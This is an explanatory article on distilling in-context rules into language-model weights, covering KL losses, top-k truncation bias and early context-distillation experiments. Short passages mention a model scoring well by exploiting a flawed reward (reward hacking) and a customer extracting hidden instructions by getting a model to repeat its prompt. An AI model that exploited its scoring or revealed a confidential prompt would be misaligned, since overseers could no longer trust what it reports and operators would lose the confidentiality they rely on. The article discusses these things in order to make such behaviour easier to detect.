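# Soft-label distillation of in-context rule-following into language-model weights: method, hyperparameters and when the learned behaviour generalises

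## What it means to move rules from the prompt into the weights

Soft-label distillation of in-context rules trains a language model to follow written rules that no longer appear in its input. It uses two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is given the rules and then a question, while the student is given only the question. Training adjusts the student until its predictions come close to the teacher's. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) named the general technique context distillation. Older kinds of distillation pass knowledge from a large model to a small one, but *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as using the same model as teacher and student, with only the teacher given the prompt. Some researchers do use a larger model as the teacher, but the method still depends on giving the teacher text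 that the student lacks.

### Tokens, logits and weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Askell and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

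pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*). The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. To write an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

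The distribution depends on the prompt and the model's weights. The prompt is the text given to the model, such as instructions, documents and the user's question. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model that training has set. Anyone can change a prompt in seconds, but the change lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. Changing the weights takes further training, and the change then applies to every later conversation.

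Such further training is usually called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a large matrix W, the adapted layer computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, in the notation of *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A and B are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α scales the adapter's output. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, less than one percent of that. Research on distilled rules uses both methods. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) trains all the weights, while *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains LoRA adapters.

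Fine-tuning a model on the text of the rules, without a teacher, has a different effect from putting the rules in its prompt. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a model whose prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 as the next token. A model trained on the same list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it picks up the pattern once somebody begins to count. Fine-tuning on a text makes the model more likely to produce text of that kind, whereas a prompt changes its predictions about what follows. A model trained on a page of discount rules may therefore get better at writing discount rules and still charge the wrong price.

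### Hard and soft labels

One of the thirty rules that Asawa and colleagues wrote for an imaginary shop gives senior citizens 15 percent off the whole purchase if they spend at least 50 dollars. Suppose a senior citizen buys a jacket for 60 dollars. Under the rule the price is 51 dollars; without it, 60. The model has written "The total in dollars is" and the next token will be a number. With invented probabilities, and treating each number as a single token, the situation might look like this:

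| Next token | Model without the rule | Model with the rule (soft label) | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 45 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 54 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| all others | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |

A hard label is one chosen token, here "51", while a soft label is the teacher's whole distribution. The soft label shows that the rule has moved most of the probability away from 60, with some of it going to 45 (the result of subtracting 15 dollars instead of 15 percent), and has barely changed the probability of 54. The rule raises the logit of 51 from about 4.5 below that of 60 to about 1.6 above it. The student has to learn this shift of roughly 6.1, and only the soft label gives its exact size.

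The difference between soft and hard labels is larger at positions where the rule does not change the most probable token. Suppose the most probable first word of the answer is "The" with or without the rule, but the rule raises the probability of "Since", as in "Since you are a senior citizen", from 0.01 to 0.30. A hard label that takes the most probable token is "The" in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the rule at all, while the soft label includes the higher probability of "Since".

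Another way to make a hard label is to draw a token at random from the teacher's distribution. Over many draws the average matches the soft label, but each draw is noisy, and about one time in seven the student would train on "60". Hinton and colleagues note that when a classifier's soft targets have the probability well spread, they carry much more information per training case than hard targets, and the training signal varies less from case to case. In one of their examples, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability of "carrot", and that ratio reflects how the classifier generalises. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) uses the nickname "dark knowledge" for this information about the other classes, and contrasts it with a one-hot label (a hard label written as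 a single 1 among zeros).

A student trained on soft labels learns the teacher's errors along with its knowledge. A student that matches the table perfectly will still charge 60 dollars about 14 percent of the time. A distilled student is therefore usually judged against the in-context baseline, which is the score of the untrained model with the rules in its prompt, rather than against a perfect score.

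### Why anyone distils rules

Rules in a prompt add computation to every query. To price one jacket, the model has to process all thirty discounts, including the ones for teachers and students. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it, takes computation that grows with the square of the input's length. The model also stores results for every prompt token in a key-value cache, and Zhong and colleagues point out that it must read this cache again for each token it writes. Saving the cache between queries therefore removes only part of the work. Slides from the ASAP Seminar report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single H100 chip outputs 10,000 tokens per second with a thousand tokens of context per user, and 130 per second with 128,000. Those figures exclude the initial reading of the prompt.

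Long prompts also take up space that the user's documents might need, because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. The prompt that Askell and colleagues used to produce a helpful assistant was 4,600 words long and filled more than half of the models' 8,192-token window. Larger windows have eased this problem, but long prompts are still unreliable because models miss relevant passages more often as their inputs grow, according to research reviewed by Zhong and colleagues.

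Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, add that users may see instructions kept in a prompt. For example, a shop might not want customers to read the terms of its staff discount, and a customer could read them by getting the model to repeat its prompt. After distillation, the prompt no longer contains the terms, but this protection is limited because a patient customer could still work out the discount by asking for prices.

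Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, instead emphasise permanence, because whatever a model learns from its prompt is lost when the context resets. Permanence is also the main drawback. If the shop cuts the seniors' discount from 15 to 10 percent, someone can edit the prompt at once, but updating the weights takes another training run, which Zhong and colleagues describe as slow and sensitive to its settings. Distillation therefore seems best suited to rules that are long, stable and constantly used.

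### Updates that people can read first

Another argument for distilling rules comes from LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety publish. The argument is that people can read a prompt before they distil it into the weights. They can also delete a sentence, test the model with what remains, and refuse the update if they dislike it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, adjusts a model's weights to raise its score on some task. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, and nobody can find this out by reading the weights.

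Suppose a shop uses an automated search to find the prompt that earns its assistant the best customer ratings, and the search produces the line "If the customer complains, apply the senior discount whatever their age." A manager reading the prompt would notice that line. If reinforcement learning had produced the same behaviour, it would be harder to notice because it would exist only as small changes to many weights.

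In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) let a language model rewrite a prompt repeatedly to raise a score, and then remove the instructions that exploit the scoring. They call methods of this type "legible learning". A model can use the cleaned prompt directly, though a comment on the LessWrong post suggests distilling it into the weights to save computation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* describes a working cycle of this sort, which alternates between searching for a better prompt and distilling the gains into the weights.

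Biddulph and colleagues describe several limits. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, so a prompt can fall short of what reinforcement learning finds. A prompt can also act indirectly. In a few cases, leftover phrases still produced some of the behaviour after the main description of the exploit was gone. A bad habit that the model already had may not appear in the prompt at all. Distillation adds another difficulty. People can read the text the teacher was working from, but that text describes the update only as far as it matches what the student learns, including how the student behaves in situations that the training never covered.

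### Five things that "generalises" can mean

Whether a distilled rule generalises is really five questions, and a student can do well on one and badly on another.

The most basic kind of generalisation is to new inputs. The training data contained a senior citizen buying a 60-dollar jacket. When a senior citizen buys two lamps for 40 dollars each, the student model should charge 68 dollars. If it fails, it has memorised some answers instead of learning the rule.

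Retention means that the model should still do everything else as well as it did before, such as translating a letter or fixing a computer program. It should also not apply the discount where it does not belong. If a school exercise says that a 70-year-old woman pays the marked price for a 60-dollar coat, the answer is 60, and a student model that answers 51 has wrongly applied the shop's discount.

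Most papers test only new inputs and retention. Ye and colleagues, for example, report accuracy on held-out questions from the datasets they trained on and a score on IF-Eval, a general test of instruction-following. They label the IF-Eval score "out-of-distribution", which is easy to misread because the score measures whether the model kept its other abilities, not whether the distilled rules work in new settings.

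Yu and colleagues use the same phrase for transfer to new datasets where the distilled rules still apply. For example, the student might train on neat lists of items and prices and then be tested on rambling customer emails, with the same seniors' discount applying to both. Testing this requires two datasets that share their rules, and such pairs are uncommon. Yu and colleagues found a suitable case in translating English sentences into formal logic, where three datasets share the same formatting rules.

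The student may become less accurate when the rules it has learned are put back in its prompt. This could easily happen in practice, say if a shop distils its discounts and an employee leaves them in the prompt. Ordinary distillation trains the student only on inputs without the rules, and Wang and colleagues observe that this leaves its behaviour with the rules unconstrained. It might, for instance, take 15 percent off twice and charge 43.35 dollars for the jacket. In June 2026, they described the loss of accuracy from restoring the rules as previously unstudied.

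The most ambitious hope is that distillation transfers to new rule sets. After distilling a shop's discounts, the model might be better at following a library's rules on fines when they appear in its prompt, or might need less training to absorb those rules into its weights. Training on many rule sets might build a general habit of checking conditions and applying the matching rule. If the model trains on only one set, it might just learn that shop's prices, and it could then become worse at following a prompt that changes the seniors' discount to 10 percent.

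## The training loss and the top-k approximation

In soft-label distillation, the loss measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, and training aims to reduce it. The loss compares the two models' predictions at every token of an answer and averages the differences.

Let c stand for the rules, x for the customer's question and y for an answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Just before token t, each model gives every token v in the vocabulary a probability:

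pₜ(v) = P_teacher(v | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

qₜ(v) = P_student(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Both models read the question and the same unfinished answer, so if they have the same weights, any difference between p and q comes from the rules. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) also lets the teacher reason on a scratch-pad before its final answer, and trains the student to produce only the final answer, without seeing the rules or the reasoning.

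### From one token to a whole answer

When the student trains on a hard label v, the standard penalty is −log q(v), which is small if the student already considered v likely. With a soft label, the penalty is the average of this over the teacher's distribution, −Σ p(v) log q(v), known as the cross-entropy. Even a perfect student can't bring this down to zero, because the teacher itself is uncertain. Subtracting the teacher's own uncertainty, −Σ p(v) log p(v), which no change to the student can affect, leaves the forward KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

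KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The reverse KL swaps the two models:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

This example returns to the 60-dollar jacket, after training has started to move the student towards the discounted price of 51 dollars. It uses invented probabilities, treats all remaining tokens as one, and takes natural logarithms, so the result is in nats.

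| Next token | Teacher p | Student q | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.877 | −0.251 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.183 | 0.458 |
| 45 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.072 | 0.241 |
| all others (tail) | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.037 | 0.092 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.585 | 0.540 |

Individual terms in a KL divergence can be negative, but their sum never is. The forward KL is large here because the student assigns too little probability to 51. The reverse KL is large mainly because the student assigns too much probability to 60 and 45.

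The loss for a whole answer of |y| tokens is the average over its positions:

L = (1/|y|) Σₜ KLₜ

Ye and colleagues average the loss within each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) instead average over all training positions, which gives long answers more weight.

A low value for either average is weak evidence that a student has learned a particular rule, because the average can hide a large disagreement at a few tokens. If an answer has 200 tokens and the models disagree only about the price, a gap of 0.585 nats at that one token adds just 0.003 to the answer's average. Disagreements do cluster in practice. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with a larger teacher on mathematics problems and found that a fifth of the positions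 accounted for 94 percent of the reverse KL.

### Answers written by the teacher or by the student

The loss needs answers on which to compare the two models. In off-policy training the teacher writes them, usually with forward KL as the measure:

L_off = average of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(pₜ‖qₜ), over questions x and answers y written by the teacher with the rules

Asawa and colleagues use this version. It works as follows:

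1. The teacher reads the rules and a question, and writes an answer.
2. The software stores the answer and the teacher's probabilities at each position.
3. The student reads the question and the stored answer, without the rules, and predicts every token of the answer in one pass.
4. The software computes the average forward KL and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

The teacher has to do its part only once. The stored answers can then serve for several rounds of training, or for several students.

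The drawback is exposure bias. During training the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. For example, if nearly all the teacher's answers open with "Since you are a senior citizen", the student may learn to write 51 only after those words. If it later opens an answer with "The total in dollars is", which its training didn't cover, it may fall back on 60. The risk grows with the length of the answer. If each token had a one percent chance of putting the student in a context that its training didn't cover, this would happen in 63 percent of 100-token answers.

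On-policy training avoids this by having the student write the answers. It usually goes together with reverse KL:

L_on = average of (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(qₜ‖pₜ), over questions x and answers y written by the student without the rules

The algorithm of Ye and colleagues has these steps:

1. The student reads a question, without the rules, and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the rules, the question and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities at each position. It writes nothing.
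3. The software computes the average reverse KL and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.
4. The updated student writes new answers for the next batch of questions.

Now the teacher does continue "The total in dollars is", and the student learns that 51 should come next. This takes more compute, because the teacher must read new answers at every step, so its probabilities can't be stored in advance. The teacher may also give poor guidance on text that it would never have written. In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) observed that their teachers became less certain as the students' answers drifted, and they cite earlier findings that a teacher's guidance is unreliable on such text.

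### Why reverse KL favours the teacher's likeliest tokens

Either the teacher or the student can write the answers, and this choice is separate from the choice between forward and reverse KL. For example, *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) runs one experiment with forward KL on student-written answers. The KL direction matters when the student cannot copy its teacher exactly, because it affects which errors the student makes.

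Imagine that the teacher opens its answers with "The" or "Since", each with probability 0.49, and leaves 0.02 for all other words. Two students imitate it badly:

| | "The" | "Since" | Other words | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student that spreads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student that concentrates | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

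Forward KL is lower for the spreading student, although 40 percent of that student's openings are words the teacher hardly ever uses. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrating student, although that student almost never opens with "Since". The two measures differ because forward KL weights each logarithm by the teacher's probability, so it increases sharply when the student neglects anything the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it increases sharply when the student writes what the teacher would not, but increases little when the student neglects one of several good options. Researchers call the two tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

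Ye and colleagues argue that mode-covering can lead to hallucinations when the student lacks the capacity to reproduce its teacher. This argument is somewhat convincing for distilled rules, since a shop would rather have one reliable way of stating the price than several unreliable ones. But reverse KL is not always better. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed collection of web text and measured how well they predicted it. The error was 2.75 with forward KL and 3.37 with reverse KL, which was worse than the 2.81 with no teacher.

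### What top-k truncation saves

Computing the KL divergence exactly requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Many current models have a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so storing each probability in two bytes takes about 300,000 bytes per position. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens. Each entry takes two bytes for the probability and four for the token's index, so k = 100 takes 600 bytes per position, about 500 times less. For 8,000 answers of 500 tokens each, this reduces storage from about 1.2 terabytes to 2.4 gigabytes.

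The student still has to compute all its logits, because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. Ryskulov and colleagues show that the loss needs just one number from that sum. If S is the set of kept tokens, M their total probability under the teacher, z(v) the student's logits and Z the sum of exp z(v) over the vocabulary, then the truncated forward KL is:

L_S = Σ_S p(v) log p(v) − Σ_S p(v) z(v) + M log Z

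Software can therefore process the answer in chunks, compute log Z for each position and discard the other logits. In tests on a single H200 chip, storing the teacher's top 100 tokens and removing the teacher from memory lowered peak memory use from 103 to 78 gigabytes, and processing the answer in chunks lowered it further to 58. The training loss stayed almost the same as with the full teacher.

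Truncation also saves memory in on-policy training, even though there are no stored probabilities to shrink. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that without truncation, a chip must hold two full sets of logits, one for each model.

The tokens that truncation drops usually have little probability. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the 15 most probable tokens held at least 99 percent of the teacher's probability at 93 percent of the positions measured. Truncation may therefore often be harmless, but the errors it introduces are all in the same direction.

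### Why stored top-k targets are biased

Keep only the teacher's top two tokens for the jacket, 51 and 60. Their probabilities sum to 0.90, and dividing by 0.90 makes them sum to one again:

| Next token | Teacher | Top-2 target |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 45 | 0.06 | 0 |
| all others | 0.04 | 0 |

A student that learns this target perfectly is more confident than its teacher. Some of the change is helpful here because 45 was a mistake, but the wrong price of 60 has also become more likely. At other positions, the dropped tokens will include good words.

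Skipping the division does not remove the bias, as Anshumann and colleagues prove. Their proof looks at the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that training makes to each logit. With the full distribution, the gradient for token v is q(v) − p(v), which is zero once the student matches the teacher. With truncation it becomes:

M q(v) − p(v) for a kept token, and M q(v) for a dropped one

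These gradients are all zero only if q(v) = p(v)/M for the kept tokens and q(v) = 0 for the rest, which is the top-2 target in the table. The truncated loss therefore moves the student away from the teacher even when the two already agree exactly. In that case, the gradient for 51 is 0.9 × 0.70 − 0.70 = −0.07, and since training moves against the gradient, it raises the probability of 51. The gradient for 45 is +0.054, so training lowers its probability.

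Anshumann and colleagues also prove that, of all ways to pick k tokens at one position and rescale their probabilities, taking the most probable tokens gives the smallest total error. That error is twice the dropped probability (0.2 for the jacket). But it has the same direction at every position, so it doesn't average out over millions of them.

Their remedy is to sample tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, say 50 times, and use the frequencies as the target. A token with probability 0.04 makes up 4 percent of the draws on average, so over many positions the target is right for the tail as well. The 50 draws include many repeats, so there are only about a dozen distinct tokens to store.

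They tested this by training models with 300 million parameters on web text, with a teacher of 3 billion:

| Teacher probabilities used | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.81 |
| Top 12 | 2.87 |
| Top 50 | 2.80 |
| Top 100 | 2.77 |
| Top 300 | 2.76 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 |
| Full vocabulary | 2.75 |

Students trained on 12 sampled tokens did as well as those trained on the full vocabulary, while students trained on the top 12 tokens did worse than those trained without a teacher. The top-12 students were also overconfident, with an average gap of 4.7 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy, compared with 0.7 for full distillation. The gradients also suggest that the problem comes from keeping only the top tokens. With 12 tokens, the top-k gradient was 58 degrees away from the full-vocabulary gradient, compared with 4 degrees for sampling. Even with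 the top 300 tokens, the angle was 30 degrees.

Top-k training did less damage when students were scored on their answers instead of their probabilities. In a larger run, a student trained on the teacher's top 50 tokens predicted text slightly worse than one trained without a teacher (2.40 against 2.37, where lower is better), but it scored higher on a set of standard tests, 57.1 against 55.6. A student trained on twelve sampled tokens scored 57.5. Tests of distilled rules also tend to score answers, such as whether the final price is correct, so they may not show much of the top-k bias.

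### A hundred samples or the top hundred

To avoid storing full soft labels, Snell and colleagues approximated each one with 100 tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution. Asawa and colleagues instead keep the teacher's 100 most probable tokens. They write that they chose the number "following Snell et al.", which makes it easy to miss that the earlier work used sampling rather than top-k.

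For the jacket, a hundred random draws would contain about 70 copies of the token 51, give or take five, about 20 of 60, six of 45 and four other tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 would appear in about one target in ten, with a weight of 0.01, so its average weight would be correct. In a top-100 list, the same token is either always present or always absent. The proof of bias therefore applies to the targets of Asawa and colleagues but not to those of Snell and colleagues.

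The bias is probably small in the shop experiments. If the top 100 tokens hold 99.9 percent of the probability, the target is too high by a factor of only 1.001. The next token is also easier to predict in an answer about a shopping bill than on a random web page, so the results on web text probably overstate the bias. It would be larger for rules that govern open-ended writing, where many words could come next.

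### What to do with the dropped probability

"Renormalising" can refer to two methods that affect the student's tail differently. The top-2 target above rescales only the teacher's probabilities and compares them with the student's full distribution, which pushes the student's tail towards zero. Other researchers rescale both models' probabilities over the kept tokens, which does not stop the tail from growing.

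For example, a student might give 51 a probability of 0.35 and 60 a probability of 0.10, the same 3.5 to 1 ratio as the teacher. After rescaling, the two models' probabilities are identical and the loss is zero, although the student puts 55 percent of its probability on other prices. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that when the teacher's probabilities decide which tokens to keep, this loss depends only on such ratios, so it does not discourage the student from putting probability on the other tokens. In one of their experiments, the teacher had 2.2 percent of its probability outside its top 256 tokens. A student trained on the top 256 ended with 7.8 percent there, and one trained on the full vocabulary ended with 4.7 percent.

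How much the top-k approximation matters seems to depend on whether the student writes the answers it trains on. Off-policy, Khanbayov and Kurban found that the choice of teacher and student mattered more than the choice of k. On-policy, at positions where the teacher was uncertain, the student's remaining KL was 4.03 with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full vocabulary. Huang and Wei saw a similar failure in on-policy training with 16 tokens. In one run, the tail's share of the probability grew from almost nothing to about 70 percent, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from above 70 percent to below 20 percent. They saw this growth when the teacher was much more capable than the student and k was 64 or less. A student learning rules from a copy of itself should be at less risk, except at the tokens that the rules change.

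Leaving out the rescaling doesn't solve the problem for reverse KL, because the student can then lower its loss by moving probability out of the kept set, where the loss doesn't count it. For a fixed set, the loss is lowest when the student gives each kept token its teacher probability divided by e (about 2.72). With the top two prices, the student with the lowest loss would put only a third of its probability on them. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes this problem and reports better results with rescaling than without.

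A simple fix is to treat all the dropped tokens as one extra token, often called a tail bucket, with their combined probability. For the jacket, the teacher's probabilities are then 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the student's are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The forward KL is 0.584, very close to the exact 0.585. A formula in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) splits this number into two parts. About 0.116 comes from the totals inside and outside the kept set, and 0.467 from the proportions within it. Rescaling both models' kept probabilities to sum to 1 discards the first part.

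The bucket preserves the tail's total probability but not how that probability is divided among tokens. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments on web text, it lowered the error with 50 tokens from 2.80 to 2.77, still above 2.75. It made a bigger difference in on-policy training, where Huang and Wei found that adding it raised the score on a mathematics test from 68.8 to 77.9 percent.

### When the student picks the tokens

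Stored targets always contain the teacher's most probable tokens. Ye and colleagues, like several others who train on-policy, keep the student's most probable tokens instead. This suits reverse KL, which gives the most weight to tokens with high probability under the student. But following a rule often requires a token with low probability under the student, which the student's top k can omit.

In the first jacket example, the untrained student's top three tokens were 60, 54 and 45, which did not include the correct price, 51. The teacher gives 51 a probability of 0.70, but a loss restricted to those three tokens never uses this. The loss does push 60 down, and some of the probability that 60 loses goes to 51. The rest goes to the other dropped tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities, regardless of the teacher's probabilities. Compared with the full reverse KL, the push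 on the logit of 51 in this example is less than half as large, and the push on the miscellaneous tokens is about twice as large. If 51 rises into the top three as 60 falls, the loss can start to raise it directly. If both models' probabilities are rescaled over the three tokens, 51 gets no push.

Real studies keep more than three tokens, so this should be much rarer in practice. Li and colleagues kept the student's top 16. The student and teacher ranked different tokens first at 14 percent of positions, and in most of those cases the teacher's top token was the student's second or third. In the failed answers they examined more closely, the teacher's top token was outside the student's top 16 at 9 percent of the disagreements. These disagreements seem to matter more than average, since replacing a single token at one of them with one from the teacher raised the chance of a correct final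 answer by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for disagreements in general.

*SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that a student's top four tokens covered 98.4 percent of the teacher's probability on programming tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but it was measured late in training, when the student had already learned much of what the teacher could teach it. The top-k approximation is most likely to miss a distilled rule at the start of training, because an arbitrary rule, such as one that requires a particular order code, may call for a token the student ranks very low.

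*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's top tokens on student-written answers. This solves this problem but creates another for rules that forbid something. If a rule bans a word, the teacher gives that word almost no probability, so the top-k list leaves it out. The student, whose prompt doesn't include the rule, may still use the word often.

Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, found a case of this kind in a model that can either answer a user directly or call a software tool, starting each call with a special token. When a direct answer was appropriate, the teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99 percent of its probability but included the tool token for only 0.4 percent of prompts. The student therefore got no correction when it overrated that token, and it called tools unnecessarily in 14.2 percent of such cases. Adding the teacher's probability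 for the tool token at every position of these answers cut this to 3.7 percent, but the share of necessary calls the student made also fell, from 91.5 to 79.1 percent.

The gap arises because their loss rescales both models' probabilities over the kept tokens. The forward KL in Asawa and colleagues' formula uses the student's full distribution, so it pushes down every dropped token and would still discourage a banned word. For losses that rescale, Shen and colleagues also tried keeping the top 32 tokens of both models. The combined list averaged 38 tokens on prompts that called for a direct answer, always included the tool token, and gave that token almost the same correction as the full vocabulary did.

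## The first experiments: a behaviour prompt and numbered task instructions

Researchers at Anthropic published their experiments with context distillation in December 2021, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the method in September 2022. These experiments are still worth studying in detail, although their models were far weaker than current ones and some of the tests were rough. The Anthropic team's recipe, which uses stored probabilities, resembles later ones, and the Berkeley group found that a student can learn the wrong thing because of its training data, not because the model is weak.

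### A prompt made of conversations

Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Their models had only learned to continue text, so they placed a long prompt before each user's message. Two members of the team wrote the prompt before any of the tests existed. The prompt, which jareddk posted on GitHub, opens with a short description of an AI that tries to be polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", followed by fourteen sample conversations. In one, a user doubts that salt matters when cooking spaghetti, and the assistant suggests making two small pots and tasting both. In another, a user asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant recommends looking it up, and when the user has no internet access, it gives its best recollection and asks the user to check the facts.

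This prompt contains few explicit rules like those a shop might write about discounts. It mostly shows example conversations, and the model has to infer the rest. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous. A distilled student would also have to learn this inferred behaviour, and could learn it only from the teacher's probabilities.

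### Training on text that neither model wrote

The loss was the forward KL divergence, but the text on which it compared the two models came from existing collections, so neither the teacher nor the student had to write any answers. Half of it was ordinary pretraining text, and half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The procedure had three steps:

1. The software put the prompt and a marker that opens a new user's turn in front of each text. It laid out the Stack Exchange material as a conversation, with the answer in the assistant's turn.
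2. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, read the result. At each position the software stored the 50 most probable next tokens and their log-probabilities.
3. The student read the text without the prompt, and training reduced the KL divergence over 51 categories, which were the 50 stored tokens and a tail bucket for everything else.

The prompt left room for only about 1,500 tokens of text at a time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) followed the same recipe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and reported more of the settings. They used batches of 32 sequences and 350 million tokens in total, with a learning rate that started at a twentieth of the pretraining rate and fell steadily to zero. If their sequences were also about 1,500 tokens long, they updated the weights roughly 7,300 times.

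Existing text is easy to use, but much of it has little to do with being an assistant. On a page from a novel, the prompt would probably rarely change the next token. The Stack Exchange half of the data was meant to be closer to real conversations.

Students of every size were trained on the same stored probabilities, so only the 52-billion-parameter student was trained on its own prompted outputs. Its loss fell to very low values in the run that Bai and colleagues plotted. Any improvement in the smaller students could have come from either the prompt or the larger model that produced the probabilities.

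### How the distilled model compared with the prompted one

The team wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse response, and measured how often a model favoured the better one. On many of their evaluations, including this one, distillation worked about as well as the prompt. It also did better than fine-tuning on the text of the prompt, but most of that advantage disappeared when the models were given two sample conversations before each question. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned a good deal from the prompt but needed examples to apply it. Similarly, in the team's counting example, the fine-tuned model needed someone to start the count.

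Another test measured toxic language. The models continued 1,000 text openings, half of them labelled toxic, and an automatic detector scored the results. The larger prompted and distilled models scored about the same, and both did better than the plain model. However, the researchers asked only the prompted and distilled models for help completing each opening with "something non-toxic", so some of the improvement may come from that request.

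On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, distillation slightly improved the largest models. The team used Lambada, a test of predicting words in stories, to check whether the models kept their existing abilities. The prompt and distillation each slightly reduced accuracy.

People also compared the models directly. Contractors held conversations in which two models answered each message, and they picked the response that they found more helpful and honest. The opponent in these comparisons was always a model of the same size with the full prompt:

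| Model | Win rate, 13 billion parameters | Win rate, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled, without the prompt | 46% | 46% |
| Prompt with a single conversation | 44% | 47% |

Distilling all fourteen conversations gave about the same result as leaving one of them in the prompt. Askell and colleagues describe this as weak evidence that distillation made the model somewhat worse. The contractors were not very sensitive judges, since they preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55 percent of the time, so the difference in quality could be larger than a 46 to 54 split suggests. They also did not compare the distilled model with an unprompted one, because an unprompted model would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation. Their choices therefore show what distillation lost relative to the prompt, but not how much it improved on having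 no prompt.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic soon used distilled models as the starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people prefer.

### Templates for the teacher and the student

A prompt about general behaviour can be distilled on almost any text, but instructions for a particular task need suitable inputs. In *Prompt Injection* (2022), Choi and colleagues trained a separate model to write them. (The title now usually refers to a way of attacking language models.) This model was first trained on existing prompts and inputs for a task, and then wrote inputs for a new prompt. The student learned from the teacher's responses to those inputs. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) describes the prompts in this work as short, containing, for example, a persona or a task instruction.

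Snell and colleagues then described context distillation in a more general form, which has four parts. For the shop they would be:

- a source of raw inputs, such as customers' questions
- a teacher template, which adds the thirty discount rules to a question
- a student template, which adds less, or nothing
- an answer extractor, which selects the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn, such as the final price without the working

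The Anthropic method is a special case in which the student template adds nothing and the extractor keeps everything.

The same framework can combine several prompts. In simultaneous distillation, training minimises the sum of their losses, L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K, so a student can learn from instructions that would not all fit into one context window. In sequential distillation, the student from one round becomes the starting point for the next, so later instructions can add to or replace earlier ones. Simultaneous distillation suits independent instructions. If a shop forbids combining its seniors' discount with its teachers' discount, a teacher model that sees only one of the two cannot demonstrate how to treat a customer who qualifies for both.

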